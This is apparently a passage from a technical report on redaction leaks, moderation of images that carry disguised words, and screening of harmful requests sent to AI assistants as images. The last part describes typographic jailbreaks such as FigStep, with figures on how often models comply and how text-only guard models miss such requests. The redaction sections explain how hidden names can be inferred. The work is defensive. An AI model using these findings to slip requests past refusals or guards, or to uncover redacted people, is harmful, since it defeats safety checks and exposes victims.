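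A judge scheduled a hearing on the exposed names in February but cancelled it when a lawyer for victims reported progress. A later order, reported in CBS News' *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*, concerns information that the department withheld rather than exposed.

The most detailed official criticism so far is a 137-page report that the House Oversight Committee published on November 10, 2026. The committee found that the Department of Justice had failed to protect numerous survivors, "presumably due to the speed" of the review. On January 5, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) had told a court that it had posted about 12,285 documents and still had more than 2 million to review.

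Speed is probably not the whole explanation. One survivor pointed out that the department had long known the victims' names, and described a list of about 50 names with only one blacked out. Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) reports that, according to filings in a lawsuit over withheld records, reviewers used Everlaw, a document review platform, and had instructions for applying redactions in batches, and the department ran a second round of review. Everlaw has generative AI features, but it is unclear whether the reviewers used them.

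### What a black bar can give away

Even when software has deleted a name completely, the gap it leaves may narrow down what the name was, because letters have different widths in most fonts. In 12-point Times New Roman, "Keller" is 30.0 points long and "Moreau" is 37.3 points, calculated from the letter widths that Bland and colleagues list, although both names have six letters. If the clinic blacked out one of these two names and left the rest of the line where it was, a reader could tell which one it had hidden by measuring the gap.

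Width alone can't separate every pair of words. "Martian", "templar" and "mineral", for example, are exactly the same length when printed in lower case.

The spacing of the remaining letters can reveal more about deleted text. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it slightly adjusts the positions of letters along each line, and each adjustment depends partly on the letters before it. If someone then deletes a name from the exported PDF, the letters to the right of the redaction bar can keep positions that depend on that name. In 12-point type, the smallest of these shifts is about 0.004 millimetres, which is too small to see, but the file stores it as a number.

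An attacker can then take a list of possible names and rule out those that would have produced a different width or spacing. Bland and colleagues simulated this with American surnames in 10-point type, choosing the most common surname among those that fitted:

| How the PDF was made | Correct guesses, Times New Roman | Correct guesses, Calibri |
|---|---|---|
| No spacing corrections, as in Google Docs, so only the width helps | 28% | 66% |
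| Word 2007 to 2016 | 59% | 81% |
| Word 2019 to 2021 | 53% | 79% |

Hidden names were much harder to identify in real documents. The researchers tested 711 of them in files released under the US Freedom of Information Act, using a far longer list of possible names. Only three could be narrowed to a single candidate, and the median was 494 candidates. In more than half the cases, no name on the list fitted.

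That is less reassuring for a small organisation, because a colleague can compare the 494 names with a staff list of 60, even if an outsider may not be able to choose among them. Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical Word PDF leaks about 13 bits about a surname, which is enough to pick out one person from about 8,000 (2¹³).

The method works if the hidden text is only a word or two, the surrounding letters have kept their exact positions, and the attacker has a list that contains the right answer. Numbers are fairly safe because digits in most fonts have the same width, so the width of the bar reveals only how many digits it covers. The same is true of all text in a typewriter font such as Courier, which Wyatt noticed in some of the Epstein files.

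The best fix is to replace the name in the original document with a fixed word such as "REDACTED" and then export the document again. The new line contains no trace of the name's length. If only the PDF is available, the publisher can black out the whole line, or at least enough neighbouring words that nobody can guess the hidden text from the context. Removing this extra text can conflict with a legal duty to release as much of a document as possible.

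### Blur, pixelation and cropping

Blurring and pixelation keep some of the original information. Pixelation divides an area into blocks and fills each block with its average colour. With 8 × 8 pixel blocks, a name covering 120 × 24 pixels becomes 15 × 3 = 45 blocks, whose shades depend on the letters. Someone who knows the font can apply the same pixelation to a list of possible names and see which one matches best. Blurred text has the same weakness, and Bland and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered both blurred and pixelated text.

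Pixelated text can be recovered when the blocks are small compared with the letters, the font and size are known or easy to guess, and there are not too many possible answers, as with a six-digit patient number, which has only a million possible values. Stronger blur makes recovery harder, but it is difficult to know how much is enough. A solid box prevents recovery because every pixel then has the same colour, whatever was there before.

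Software flaws can leave cropped content in the file. In 2023, Simon Aarons and David Buchanan disclosed a flaw called aCropalypse in Markup, the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones. When someone cropped a screenshot, Markup wrote the new picture over the beginning of the old file but did not cut off the rest. If the old file was 900 kilobytes and the new picture was 300, the last 600 kilobytes of the old file were still there. Image viewers stop at the end of the new picture, so nothing looked wrong, but Buchanan showed that software could rebuild part of the original.

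SecurityWeek's *Google Pixel Vulnerability Allows Recovery of Cropped Screenshots* reports that the flaw had existed since 2018. Daring Fireball's *‘aCropalypse’* (2023) reports that Windows screenshot tools had a similar bug.

Recovery requires the file exactly as the faulty editor saved it. Pixel Envy's *Google Pixel Screenshots Are Vulnerable to Revealing Cropped and Edited Areas* explains that the leftover data is lost when a website or another program decodes the picture and writes it out again (re-encoding). Google fixed Markup in its March 2023 update, but the update can't repair screenshots that people have already shared. Opening an old cropped screenshot in another program and exporting it as a new file creates a copy without the leftover data.

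Other programs deliberately keep the cropped parts so that users can restore them later. Word normally stores the whole picture unless the user chooses to delete the cropped areas. Cropping a page in a PDF editor usually hides the margins but leaves their contents in the file. Cropping the picture in an image editor before inserting it avoids both problems.

### Turning every page into an image

Many publishers use a simpler method called flattening, which converts each finished page into a picture. If they build a new PDF from the pictures alone, the text layer, comments, hidden layers and exact letter positions disappear. The Justice Department did much of this for the December files. It also converted photographs to a format without camera metadata and saved them at only 96 dots per inch, which made small print much harder to read.

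Flattening also makes the width of a bar less precise. For 235,560 possible names, Bland and colleagues found that the exact width of the gap could take 2,017 different values on average, which leaves about 117 names per width. At 300 dots per inch, only 252 widths remained distinguishable, or about 935 names per width. At 600 dots per inch, 377 widths remained distinguishable. An attacker may be able to learn more than these numbers suggest, because the grey pixels at the edges of letters contain information that the test ignored.

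Flattened pages are harder to search and harder to use with a screen reader, which depends on text and on tags that mark headings, tables and the reading order. None of the 4,085 December PDFs had tags. Some had text from OCR, but Wyatt found it of variable quality, so a search for a word can miss pages that contain it. Running better OCR on the flattened pages improves search, but running it before redaction puts the hidden name back into the text layer. Someone still has to add the tags and describe the pictures.

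Flattening does not remove visible content. A vision model reads a flattened page as easily as any other, so it can still detect a name that the detector missed, a face, or a bar that represents one patient. If a name is faintly legible through highlighter, it will remain so after flattening.

Flattening therefore makes sense for scans, which are already images, and for files of unknown history. When the publisher has the original document, deleting the content there and exporting a tagged PDF protects privacy at least as well and keeps the report usable, so it is clearly the better choice for the clinic.

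### Trying to recover the content

The last step is for someone who did not do the redaction to try to recover the removed content from the finished file. They need the exact file that will be released and a list of everything that should be gone. They should keep the list separate from the file.

1. Select all the text, paste it into a plain text editor and search for each item on the list. Search for parts as well, such as the surname alone, the start of an email address or the last four digits of a number.
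2. Repeat the search with at least two extraction tools. Wyatt ran two common utilities on the December files, and they disagreed about the PDF version of 3,608 of them because one ignored later additions to the files.
3. List the metadata, comments, attachments, layers and earlier versions. Decompress the file before searching it, because an ordinary search can't read compressed parts.
4. Extract every picture and open it separately. A box drawn on the page will be missing from the extracted picture, and cropped edges may reappear.
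5. Convert each page to an image and turn up the brightness and contrast. A sound box stays one even colour. Bland and colleagues automated a related test by looking for stored letters in areas where every pixel has the same colour.
6. Read the page and try to guess what is under each box from its width and the words around it. A vision model that the organisation trusts with the data can try too. A correct guess means that the box is too small or the context says too much.
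7. Search for the same names in every other file that will go out at the same time, including older versions. Checking a release too large to read in full needs sampling as well.

If any of these steps recovers something, starting again from the original is safest. Covering only what was recovered leaves the cause in place, and the same fault has probably affected other pages.

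## Moderating uploaded images that carry disguised words

Some users of social networks and dating apps upload pictures containing messages that people can read but the platform's moderation system is meant to miss. The message might be a slur, an extremist slogan or the address of a banned website. It is intended for people, unlike a harmful request typed into an image for an AI assistant or an instruction aimed at the model.

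### From image spam to hateful memes

In the mid-2000s, spammers put their advertisements for shares and medicines in pictures because email filters inspected only text. Filter makers added OCR, and spammers responded with speckled backgrounds, wavy letters and small random changes to each copy. OCR often failed to read these advertisements, though people still could.

Even perfect OCR may not be enough to moderate memes. The caption "Look who turned up for work today" is harmless under a photograph of a sleeping cat but insulting under one of someone from an ethnic minority, although neither the words nor the picture would break a rule alone. Facebook released the Hateful Memes benchmark in 2020 to test whether models could interpret words and pictures together. In some of its examples, changing only the picture or only the caption makes a hateful meme harmless.

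Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, sent 11,605 of these memes to OpenAI's free moderation service, which flagged 11.5%. Many of the memes are harmless, but the service also doesn't check images for every kind of abuse. It checks them for sexual content, violence and self-harm, while its documentation lists hate and harassment as categories for text only. A platform can run OCR and submit the transcript as text, which would catch a slur but not an insult that depends on the picture.

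### SmuggleBench

Li and colleagues published SmuggleBench, a benchmark of 1,700 images with disguised messages, in April 2026. They used software to group about a million web images by similarity, then had specialists reduce the groups to nine kinds of disguise. The team generated the 600 images with low-contrast text or illusions and took the other 1,100 from the web. Three people checked each image, and it stayed in only if at least two could clearly read the message.

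Each model had to transcribe the text in the image and then label the image safe or unsafe. A miss is a disguised image that the model labelled safe. The text extraction rate is the share of images for which the model's answer contained every character of the harmful message.

| Disguise | Expected failure | Images | GPT-5 missed | GPT-5 extracted | Gemini 2.5 Pro missed | Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted |
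|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | Reading | 200 | 98.0% | 18.2% | 80.0% | 40.2% |
| Partly covered text | Reading | 200 | 98.9% | 9.7% | 82.9% | 22.7% |
| Low contrast | Reading | 200 | 99.5% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 5.5% |
| Handwriting | Reading | 200 | 95.4% | 15.8% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| Distorted lettering | Reading | 200 | 100.0% | 11.1% | 91.0% | 21.1% |
| Illusions, with words formed by the scenery | Reading | 400 | 99.5% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
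| Message buried in a lot of other text | Meaning | 100 | 98.0% | 42.3% | 84.0% | 62.6% |
| Message made to look like an everyday object, such as a receipt | Meaning | 100 | 99.0% | 58.0% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| Message split into a visual puzzle | Meaning | 100 | 99.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Average of the nine disguises | | 1,700 | 98.6% | 21.6% | 84.5% | 36.5% |

Comparing the detection and extraction rates helps separate failures to read the text from failures to understand it. GPT-5 missed 99.5% of the illusions and extracted the text from only 0.3%, so almost all of these misses were failures to read the text. When the message looked like an everyday object, GPT-5 extracted the text from 58% of images but caught only 1%, so it extracted the text from at least 57% and still called them safe.

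The same subtraction shows that the division into reading and meaning isn't clean. GPT-5 extracted 18.2% of the tiny messages but caught only 2.0%, so it read at least 16% of them and let them through. It may not have recognized some of these as harmful. For example, a web address can look harmless to anyone who doesn't know where it leads.

The extraction rate is also a fairly crude measure. It ignores the order of the characters, so a long transcript can contain all the letters of a short English message by chance. This could inflate the rate for messages buried in other text. But one wrong character counts as a complete failure.

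### Tests of newer models

OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues also tested 28 models on about a tenth of the images. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest miss rate, 82.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 83.2%. The sample is small, with only about seven images for one of the disguises, and these models are now out of date too.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, tested newer models in October. Their 1,076 images came from a working moderation system and are mostly profile photos. Web addresses, contact details and slogans form part of the large shapes in the picture, so people can read them by squinting or stepping back.

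The researchers scored transcripts from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses. Six people scored 98.6. The models received either the original or a shrunken copy:

| Model | Original image | One-eighth of the width and height | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
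| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with special training | 88.6 | 49.6 | 76.1 |

These scores measure reading rather than safety verdicts, so they aren't comparable with SmuggleBench's miss rates. Peng and colleagues describe the images as failures from real moderation, which makes them harder than average. Still, the scores are good evidence that models still had this weakness in mid-2026.

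The training in the last row uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives the original image, a shrunken version and the correct transcript. The student copy receives only the original and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text. Most of the training pictures were synthetic, but the student did well on the real ones. Its score on a test of questions about ordinary documents fell slightly, from 95.9 to 93.0.

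The model scored 29.3 when the researchers retrained only its language part and 71.1 when they retrained only its vision part. So the weakness is mostly in how the model encodes the picture.

### Prompting, training and the base rate

One of the two defences Li and colleagues tried was a longer prompt for Qwen3-VL-235B, with instructions to look for strange textures, transcribe all the text and consider hidden meanings before deciding. The miss rate fell from 90.4% to 83.2%, while the false positive rate on 1,700 harmless web images rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. The prompt helped most with visual puzzles, where misses fell from 91% to 76%. It made no difference to illusions, where the model still missed 99% because it couldn't read the words.

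The other defence was to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of the disguised images and half of the harmless ones. On the remaining halves, misses fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, but false positives rose from 1.6% to 8.2%.

That is a large improvement, but the model did not become much better at reading, as its average extraction rate rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. It flagged 84.6% of the illusions and extracted the text from 9.0%, so it flagged at least 75% of them without correctly extracting the text. Li and colleagues infer that it mainly learned what the disguises look like. If so, it will probably flag harmless art in the same style and miss words disguised in new styles. Neither problem would show up in the test, because its disguised images resembled the training set and its harmless ones were general web pictures.

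The false positive rate matters a great deal when disguised images are rare. If p is the share of uploads with a disguised message, r the share of those that the filter catches and f its false positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a platform receives a million images and 1,000 of them are disguised. The trained model catches 86.5% of the 1,000, or 865. It also flags 8.2% of the other 999,000, or about 82,000 harmless images.

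| Set-up | Disguised images caught, of 1,000 | Harmless images flagged, of 999,000 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard prompt | 96 | 14,985 | 1 in 157 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, step-by-step prompt | 168 | 41,958 | 1 in 251 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 50 | 15,984 | 1 in 321 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 865 | 81,918 | 1 in 96 |

The step-by-step prompt catches 72 more images but produces about 27,000 extra false alarms, or 375 for each additional catch. Training produces about 81 for each, so it is the better option here, but at ten seconds per image, a reviewer would still need 230 hours to check the trained model's flags. The false positive rate is uncertain by about two percentage points either way because the test had only 850 harmless images.

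A platform can improve these odds by running the filter where disguised messages are more common. If 1% of new accounts' profile photos carried them, instead of 0.1%, about one flag in 10 would be correct.

A second, independent check also helps. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and removed 95% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 780 disguised images and 4,100 harmless ones, so about one flag in six would be correct. The gain would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes, as with two redaction tools.

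### Hateful illusions

The illusions in SmuggleBench resemble those in an earlier study, *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an image generator to embed 62 hateful phrases and symbols in harmless scenes such as forests and deserts. People could recognise the message in 1,571 of the 1,860 resulting pictures.

The best of six moderation classifiers flagged 20.9% of the pictures with hidden phrases and 24.5% of those with hidden symbols. The best of nine vision models flagged 10.2% and 9.0%, respectively. The models often flagged the same hateful messages when they were shown plainly. GPT-4o, for example, flagged all of the plain messages but only 2% to 3% of the illusions.

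Qu and colleagues looked for the cause in CLIP, an image encoder that many vision models use. Pictures of the same scene had similar CLIP vectors whatever message they contained. The vectors represented the trees and buildings but very little of the large shape they formed together.

Blurring the pictures and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%, and the best classifier's from 21% to 82%. The researchers measured these rates only on hateful images, so the treatment might also have made the models flag harmless ones.

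In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) tested for false alarms by including harmless illusions with hidden digits among the hateful images. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless images passed, so guessing scores about 50%. Single filters, such as one fixed blur, scored at most about 60%. These filters revealed some messages but also caused false alarms.

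### Viewing an image at several scales

Chen and Soydaner got much better results by combining seven versions of each image: the original, one with more contrast, one that shows edges, three that separate foreground from background, and one with strong blurring. The system has a library of known hateful messages and makes the same seven versions of each. It then scores how well the upload matches a message m:

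score(m) = w₁ × s₁(m) + w₂ × s₂(m) + … + w₇ × s₇(m)

Here s₁(m) is the similarity between the first version of the upload and the first version of the message, and the other terms compare the later versions in the same way. The weights add up to 1, and the system sets them separately for each upload. For a faint message, it usually gives more weight to the blurred version. The message with the highest score is taken as the likely one, and another part of the system decides whether the image is harmful.

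The system's balanced accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 79.5% when it had only the original image and 89.1% when it weighted all seven versions equally. It caught about 96% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless digit illusions. Ordinary photographs may cause fewer false alarms, but the test did not include any. The system is also less accurate on families of symbols it wasn't trained on, and it can't match a slogan or web address that isn't in its library.

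One extra version of an image is not enough because different messages are legible at different scales. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested 300 images in which sharp outlines spell one text and soft shading spells another in the same place. People read both texts in 96% of the images. At 512 × 512 pixels, six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually read the outlines, but none read the shading in more than 1% of images. At 64 × 64 pixels, the models read the shading in 94% to 100% of images, but neither models nor people could read the outlines.

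Images that carry disguised words are particularly hard to moderate because the model transcribes the harmless text fluently and correctly, and nothing in its answer suggests there is more to find. Telling the models about both layers of text didn't solve this, and several invented a second text. The test used only one lettering style and English phrases, so results may differ for other designs.

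Tiny text needs enlargement instead. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) estimates that in a photo of 7680 × 4320 pixels, capital letters must be 11 to 13 pixels high for Claude and Gemini models at their default settings to read them half the time. A person can easily zoom in on smaller letters. OpenAI's default setting rejected the photo as too large, so two GPT models never received it.

Vohra and Xu then asked 601 questions about small details in large photos. Sending an overview and up to nine enlarged tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for Claude and Gemini. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 50.7% to 83.7%, because the tiles avoided the size limit. Asking the model which region to enlarge, then sending only that region, worked about as well and used about 40% of the image tokens. However, the questions named the object to look for. A moderator doesn't know whether there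 is any hidden text, so tiles are probably safer.

A platform could combine these findings as follows:

1. Confirm that the service accepted the image. An error message must not count as a "safe" verdict.
2. Send the whole picture, so that the model can relate a caption to what it shows.
3. Send enlarged tiles that overlap slightly, so that a word on a boundary appears whole in at least one.
4. Send shrunken and blurred copies, including one with stronger contrast.
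5. Transcribe each version separately, then judge all the text together with the original picture.

Checking extra versions of an upload can also help against simple changes to an image. Alecci and colleagues found that inverting the colours made OpenAI's service pass 21% of the memes it had previously flagged. On pornographic pictures, the same change reversed 44% of the unsafe verdicts from Amazon's service, 8% from OpenAI's and 6% from Google's. Sending an inverted copy of each upload would undo this particular change. The researchers recommend using such services as one layer among several.

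Every added version is another chance for a false alarm, though. If a filter wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless images and its errors on different versions are independent, flagging an upload when any of seven versions looks unsafe gives a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − 0.015)⁷ ≈ 10%

That would be about 100,000 harmless images out of the million. The real figure would be lower, because the versions come from the same picture and their errors overlap. The platform therefore has to measure the false positive rate of the whole procedure, not of one version.

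### Human review and appeals

Human reviewers need to look at several versions of an image too, because a reviewer who opens only the original may dismiss a correct flag. In the illusion study, the annotators recognised 540 of the 1,571 hateful messages only after blurring the picture or zooming out. They also had a list of possible messages, which an ordinary moderator might not have.

The review screen should therefore show the original, the version that triggered the flag, and the transcript or matching symbol. Chen and Soydaner's system can supply all three because it records which version had the most weight and which message matched. The model trained on SmuggleBench often could not, because it flagged many images without reading the words in them.

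Reviewers will still disagree about some images. Qu and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 for phrases and 0.73 for symbols (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), even though annotators only had to decide whether the message was visible. Deciding whether a meme is hateful leaves more room for disagreement. According to *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), most moderation benchmarks merge annotators' labels into one official answer, so a model can lose points for agreeing with a minority of annotators. For borderline memes, it makes sense to ask a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision.

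Only one flag in 96 is correct, so automatic removal would take down about 82,000 harmless pictures to stop 865 disguised ones. Flagged images should therefore be reviewed rather than removed automatically. A platform might hide a flagged picture from others until the review is done, but that would also affect mostly innocent users.

People whose pictures are removed need a way to challenge the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to explain removals and accept complaints for at least six months afterwards. Platforms may not decide those complaints by automation alone. An explanation such as "hateful content" is of little use to someone who shared an illusion without noticing the message. Showing that person the blurred version would let them understand the decision or point out that the shape is only a tree.

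Appeals can reveal false alarms but not misses, because nobody appeals when a disguised message is approved. Checking a random sample of approved images is a slow way to find misses. In the example, the trained model misses 135 disguised images among about 917,000 that it passes, so a sample of 10,000 would contain only one or two. Moderators can find more through user reports, and adding known disguised images to the queue gives a better estimate of the miss rate with far fewer reviews.

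## Screening requests to an assistant that arrive as images

A user who wants help that an AI assistant should refuse can put the request in an image and ask the assistant to follow it. A text filter that checks only the typed message will miss the request. The words in the image can be large and clear because the user wants the model to read them, whereas people on social platforms disguise words to get them past the moderation system. The user is seeking a forbidden answer, unlike a third party who puts instructions in an image to take over someone else's assistant.

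Two things can stop such a request: the model's own training to refuse, and a separate screening step.

### Why refusals may not carry over from text

Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests. Most of these are text because, as *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) notes, unsafe examples with images are much harder to collect. A request in a picture reaches the language model as vectors from the vision encoder, and these may not resemble anything in its refusal training.

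Two early benchmarks use images to test how often a model goes along with harmful requests, which is called the attack success rate. FigStep turns a prohibited request into a picture of text and adds a harmless typed instruction. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), a study from the technology company Cisco, reports that FigStep had an attack success rate of 82.5% on six open models. MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with pictures related to their subject, some of which contain the key words. Its pictures of text could raise the attack success rate from 5% to 77%.

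Newer models do much better, but the gap has not closed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, gave six models 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, first as text and then as an image with text:

| Model | Refused as text | Refused as image with text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 42% | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 57% |
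| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 47% |

The models mostly interpreted the requests correctly. When the four open models (the first four in the table) did not refuse an image request, an average of 92% of their answers at least partly addressed it.

The researchers then looked inside the open models. At one layer, a model represents each request as a vector e. They found the direction d that leads from harmless text requests to refused ones, and measured how far along it each request lay:

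score = (e − m) · d

Here m is the average vector for harmless requests in the same format. The model tends to refuse once the score passes a threshold. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the harmful text requests passed the threshold, but only 43% of the image versions did.

The refusal mechanism still worked with images. When the researchers pushed harmless image requests along d, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. When they pushed the requests equally far in the opposite direction or an unrelated one, the models refused at most 18%. Retraining the models to move harmful image requests past the threshold raised the average refusal rate to 99% and reduced general performance by less than 2%.

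*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found that an image can also push a harmless request towards refusal, so a model may be too permissive with some images and too strict with others.

### The Cisco study

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg compared text and image requests using 1,000 harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. They sent each prompt as text and as black type on a white 1024 × 1024 pixel image, in 12 font sizes. They turned off the cloud provider's guardrails for the three commercial models. GPT-4o judged the answers, counting any that contained information useful for the harmful purpose as compliance, even with a warning.

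| Model | Complied as text | Image, 6 pixels | Image, 10 pixels | Image, 20 pixels | Image, 28 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 0.3% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 1.2% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 73.5% | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 23.9% | 43.1% | 48.2% | 46.0% |

At 20 pixels, GPT-4o and Claude complied far less often with requests sent as images than with requests sent as text. Compliance rates for the two formats were almost equal for Qwen3-VL and fairly close for Mistral. Sending a request as an image therefore does not always make a model more likely to comply.

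Trouble reading the images probably explains why GPT-4o and Claude complied so rarely at 6 pixels. It probably doesn't explain the gap at 20 pixels, because larger type should then have narrowed the gap, but compliance levelled off at about 10 pixels. This evidence is indirect, because the models' reading ability is inferred from how often they complied, not from transcripts.

A model that reads text in images poorly is not always safer. In *Text2VLM* (2025), models often understood text in images less well than ordinary text, yet they refused harmful requests less often when part of the request was in an image.

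The choice of prompts explains more of the gap. SALAD-Bench's attack prompts already contain tricks for getting past refusals. In 229 of the 1,000, the trick is a string of characters that a program optimised for text input. GPT-4o complied with 76% of these as text and 5% as images. These prompts account for more than half of GPT-4o's overall gap and about two fifths of Claude's. The strings may stop working when they become pixels, in which case the study partly measures how well text attacks work after conversion to an image.

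Results differ for plainly worded requests. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a study of guardrails, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 such requests to three open models, both as text and as images. Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 45 as text and 60 as images. InternVL3-8B went from 5 to 8 and Qwen3-VL-8B from 3 to 6, differences too small to mean much. A developer therefore has to test both text and image requests on the model in use, particularly since OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models than those in the Cisco study.

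Image quality also affects how often models comply. Heavy blur cut compliance from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved compliance for Claude and Mistral but made no difference for GPT-4o. A service could therefore change how often its model complies just by changing how it compresses or resizes uploads.

### Embedding distance

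The Cisco researchers also looked for a cheap way to flag risky images. An embedding model turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, and places similar content close together. If both vectors have length 1, the distance between a picture of text and the text itself is

distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity)

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. Identical vectors have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones about 1.41. With one embedding model, JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.115 at 20 pixels, which corresponds to a rise in similarity from 0.20 to 0.38.

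Across the 12 font sizes, compliance was higher at shorter distances (correlations of −0.71 to −0.93). In a Cisco blog post, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest using distance to decide which images need a closer check.

However, each correlation is based on 12 averages. Larger type both shortens the distance and makes the request readable, so the signal mostly measures legibility rather than harm. An image of a harmless cake recipe in clear type would also be close to its own text. When the researchers grouped the prompts by type of attack, GPT-4o complied with none of the prompts in the group with the shortest average distance (1.07), but with 38% of those in a group at 1.12.

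A screening system also doesn't have the source text in advance, so it would have to compare the image with OCR output or a library of known attacks. A service could use distance to pick out images with readable writing for a check that takes more compute, but it would skip dangerous requests that depend on a picture without words.

### Three ways to screen a request

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks where the elevator is and attaches a photograph of flames and smoke. The question and the photograph are each harmless alone, but someone who followed directions to the elevator could die.

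One design runs OCR on the image and passes the extracted words to a text classifier. In the fire example, OCR might return the word "Exit" or nothing at all, so the classifier would let the question through. The design works much better when the request is written in the image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies FigStep and MM-SafetyBench as tests in which the harmful content is in the image. OCR can recover that content when it is written as text.

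Without OCR, a text classifier can't read requests that arrive as images. In the guardrail study, Zhang and colleagues tested two text-only guards on 100 harmful requests. When the requests were sent as text, WildGuard blocked all 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. When the same words were sent as images, neither guard blocked any. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts images, blocked 99 in both formats.

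The total number of refusals can hide this failure. With Llama Guard 3 in front of InternVL3, the system refused 91 of the 100 image requests, but all 91 refusals came from the model. Pixtral refused far fewer requests on its own, and it gave harmful answers to about 60 of the 100 with either text-only guard, compared with two with GuardReasoner-VL. Developers should therefore log whether the guard or the model refused each request.

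The text classifier also needs the typed message and the OCR words together, because "How do I make this?" means little without the label in the picture. *DefenSee* (2025) combines them and compares each request with known harmless examples to reduce false refusals. OCR remains a weak point because a model can sometimes read an image that OCR cannot, as Cisco found in later work reported in *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* (Underhill, 2026).

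An image classifier judges the picture without the question. It can stop a violent or sexual photograph, but it should pass the photograph of the fire, since news sites publish pictures like it. It can also miss harm that comes from several pictures together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested moderation systems on sets of individually harmless images joined into one, some of which were harmful in combination. Moderation services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, caught 71% but wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones.

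The third design uses a guard model, which is trained to judge whether a request or an answer is safe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL both accept text and images together, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes GuardReasoner-VL as reasoning about a case before giving a verdict. Such a guard at least has the information it needs to connect the fire with the elevator. It should also receive the earlier conversation, because a user may send the photograph first and ask about the elevator two messages later.

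### How well guard models work

A model can still misjudge a request when it has all the information. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 guards and general models in October. The tests included SIUO, in which the text and the image are each harmless alone but dangerous together. They also paired ordinary images with wording typical of attacks, such as a request to explain the activity in the picture. These pairs were all harmless, so every flag was a false positive.

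| Model | FigStep caught | MM-SafetyBench caught | SIUO caught | Harmless images with ordinary questions flagged | Harmless images with suspicious wording flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90% | 70% | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95% | 93% | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77% | 35% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| MultiGuard | 100% | 100% | 51% | 0% | 84% |
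| Average of all 15 | 78% | 68% | 39% | 17% | 46% |

MultiGuard scored perfectly on the first two tests, but it was probably reacting to the wording, since it also flagged 79% of requests after the researchers replaced the pictures with blank ones. OmniGuard-7B rarely flags harmless requests but misses almost every harmful combination. Two general models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5, balance these two kinds of error better than any of the three dedicated guards in the table.

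A guard can also be good at one kind of judgement and bad at another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored guards separately on images, requests and answers in *SafeAtlas-VL*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 guard had an F1 of 0.85 on requests with an image but 0.27 on images alone. The low image score may be acceptable for an assistant, since users often ask legitimate questions about disturbing pictures, but it would be a serious weakness on a photo-sharing site. The request labels combined the verdicts of three existing guards, which often disagreed, so small differences in request scores mean little.

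### False refusals and better responses

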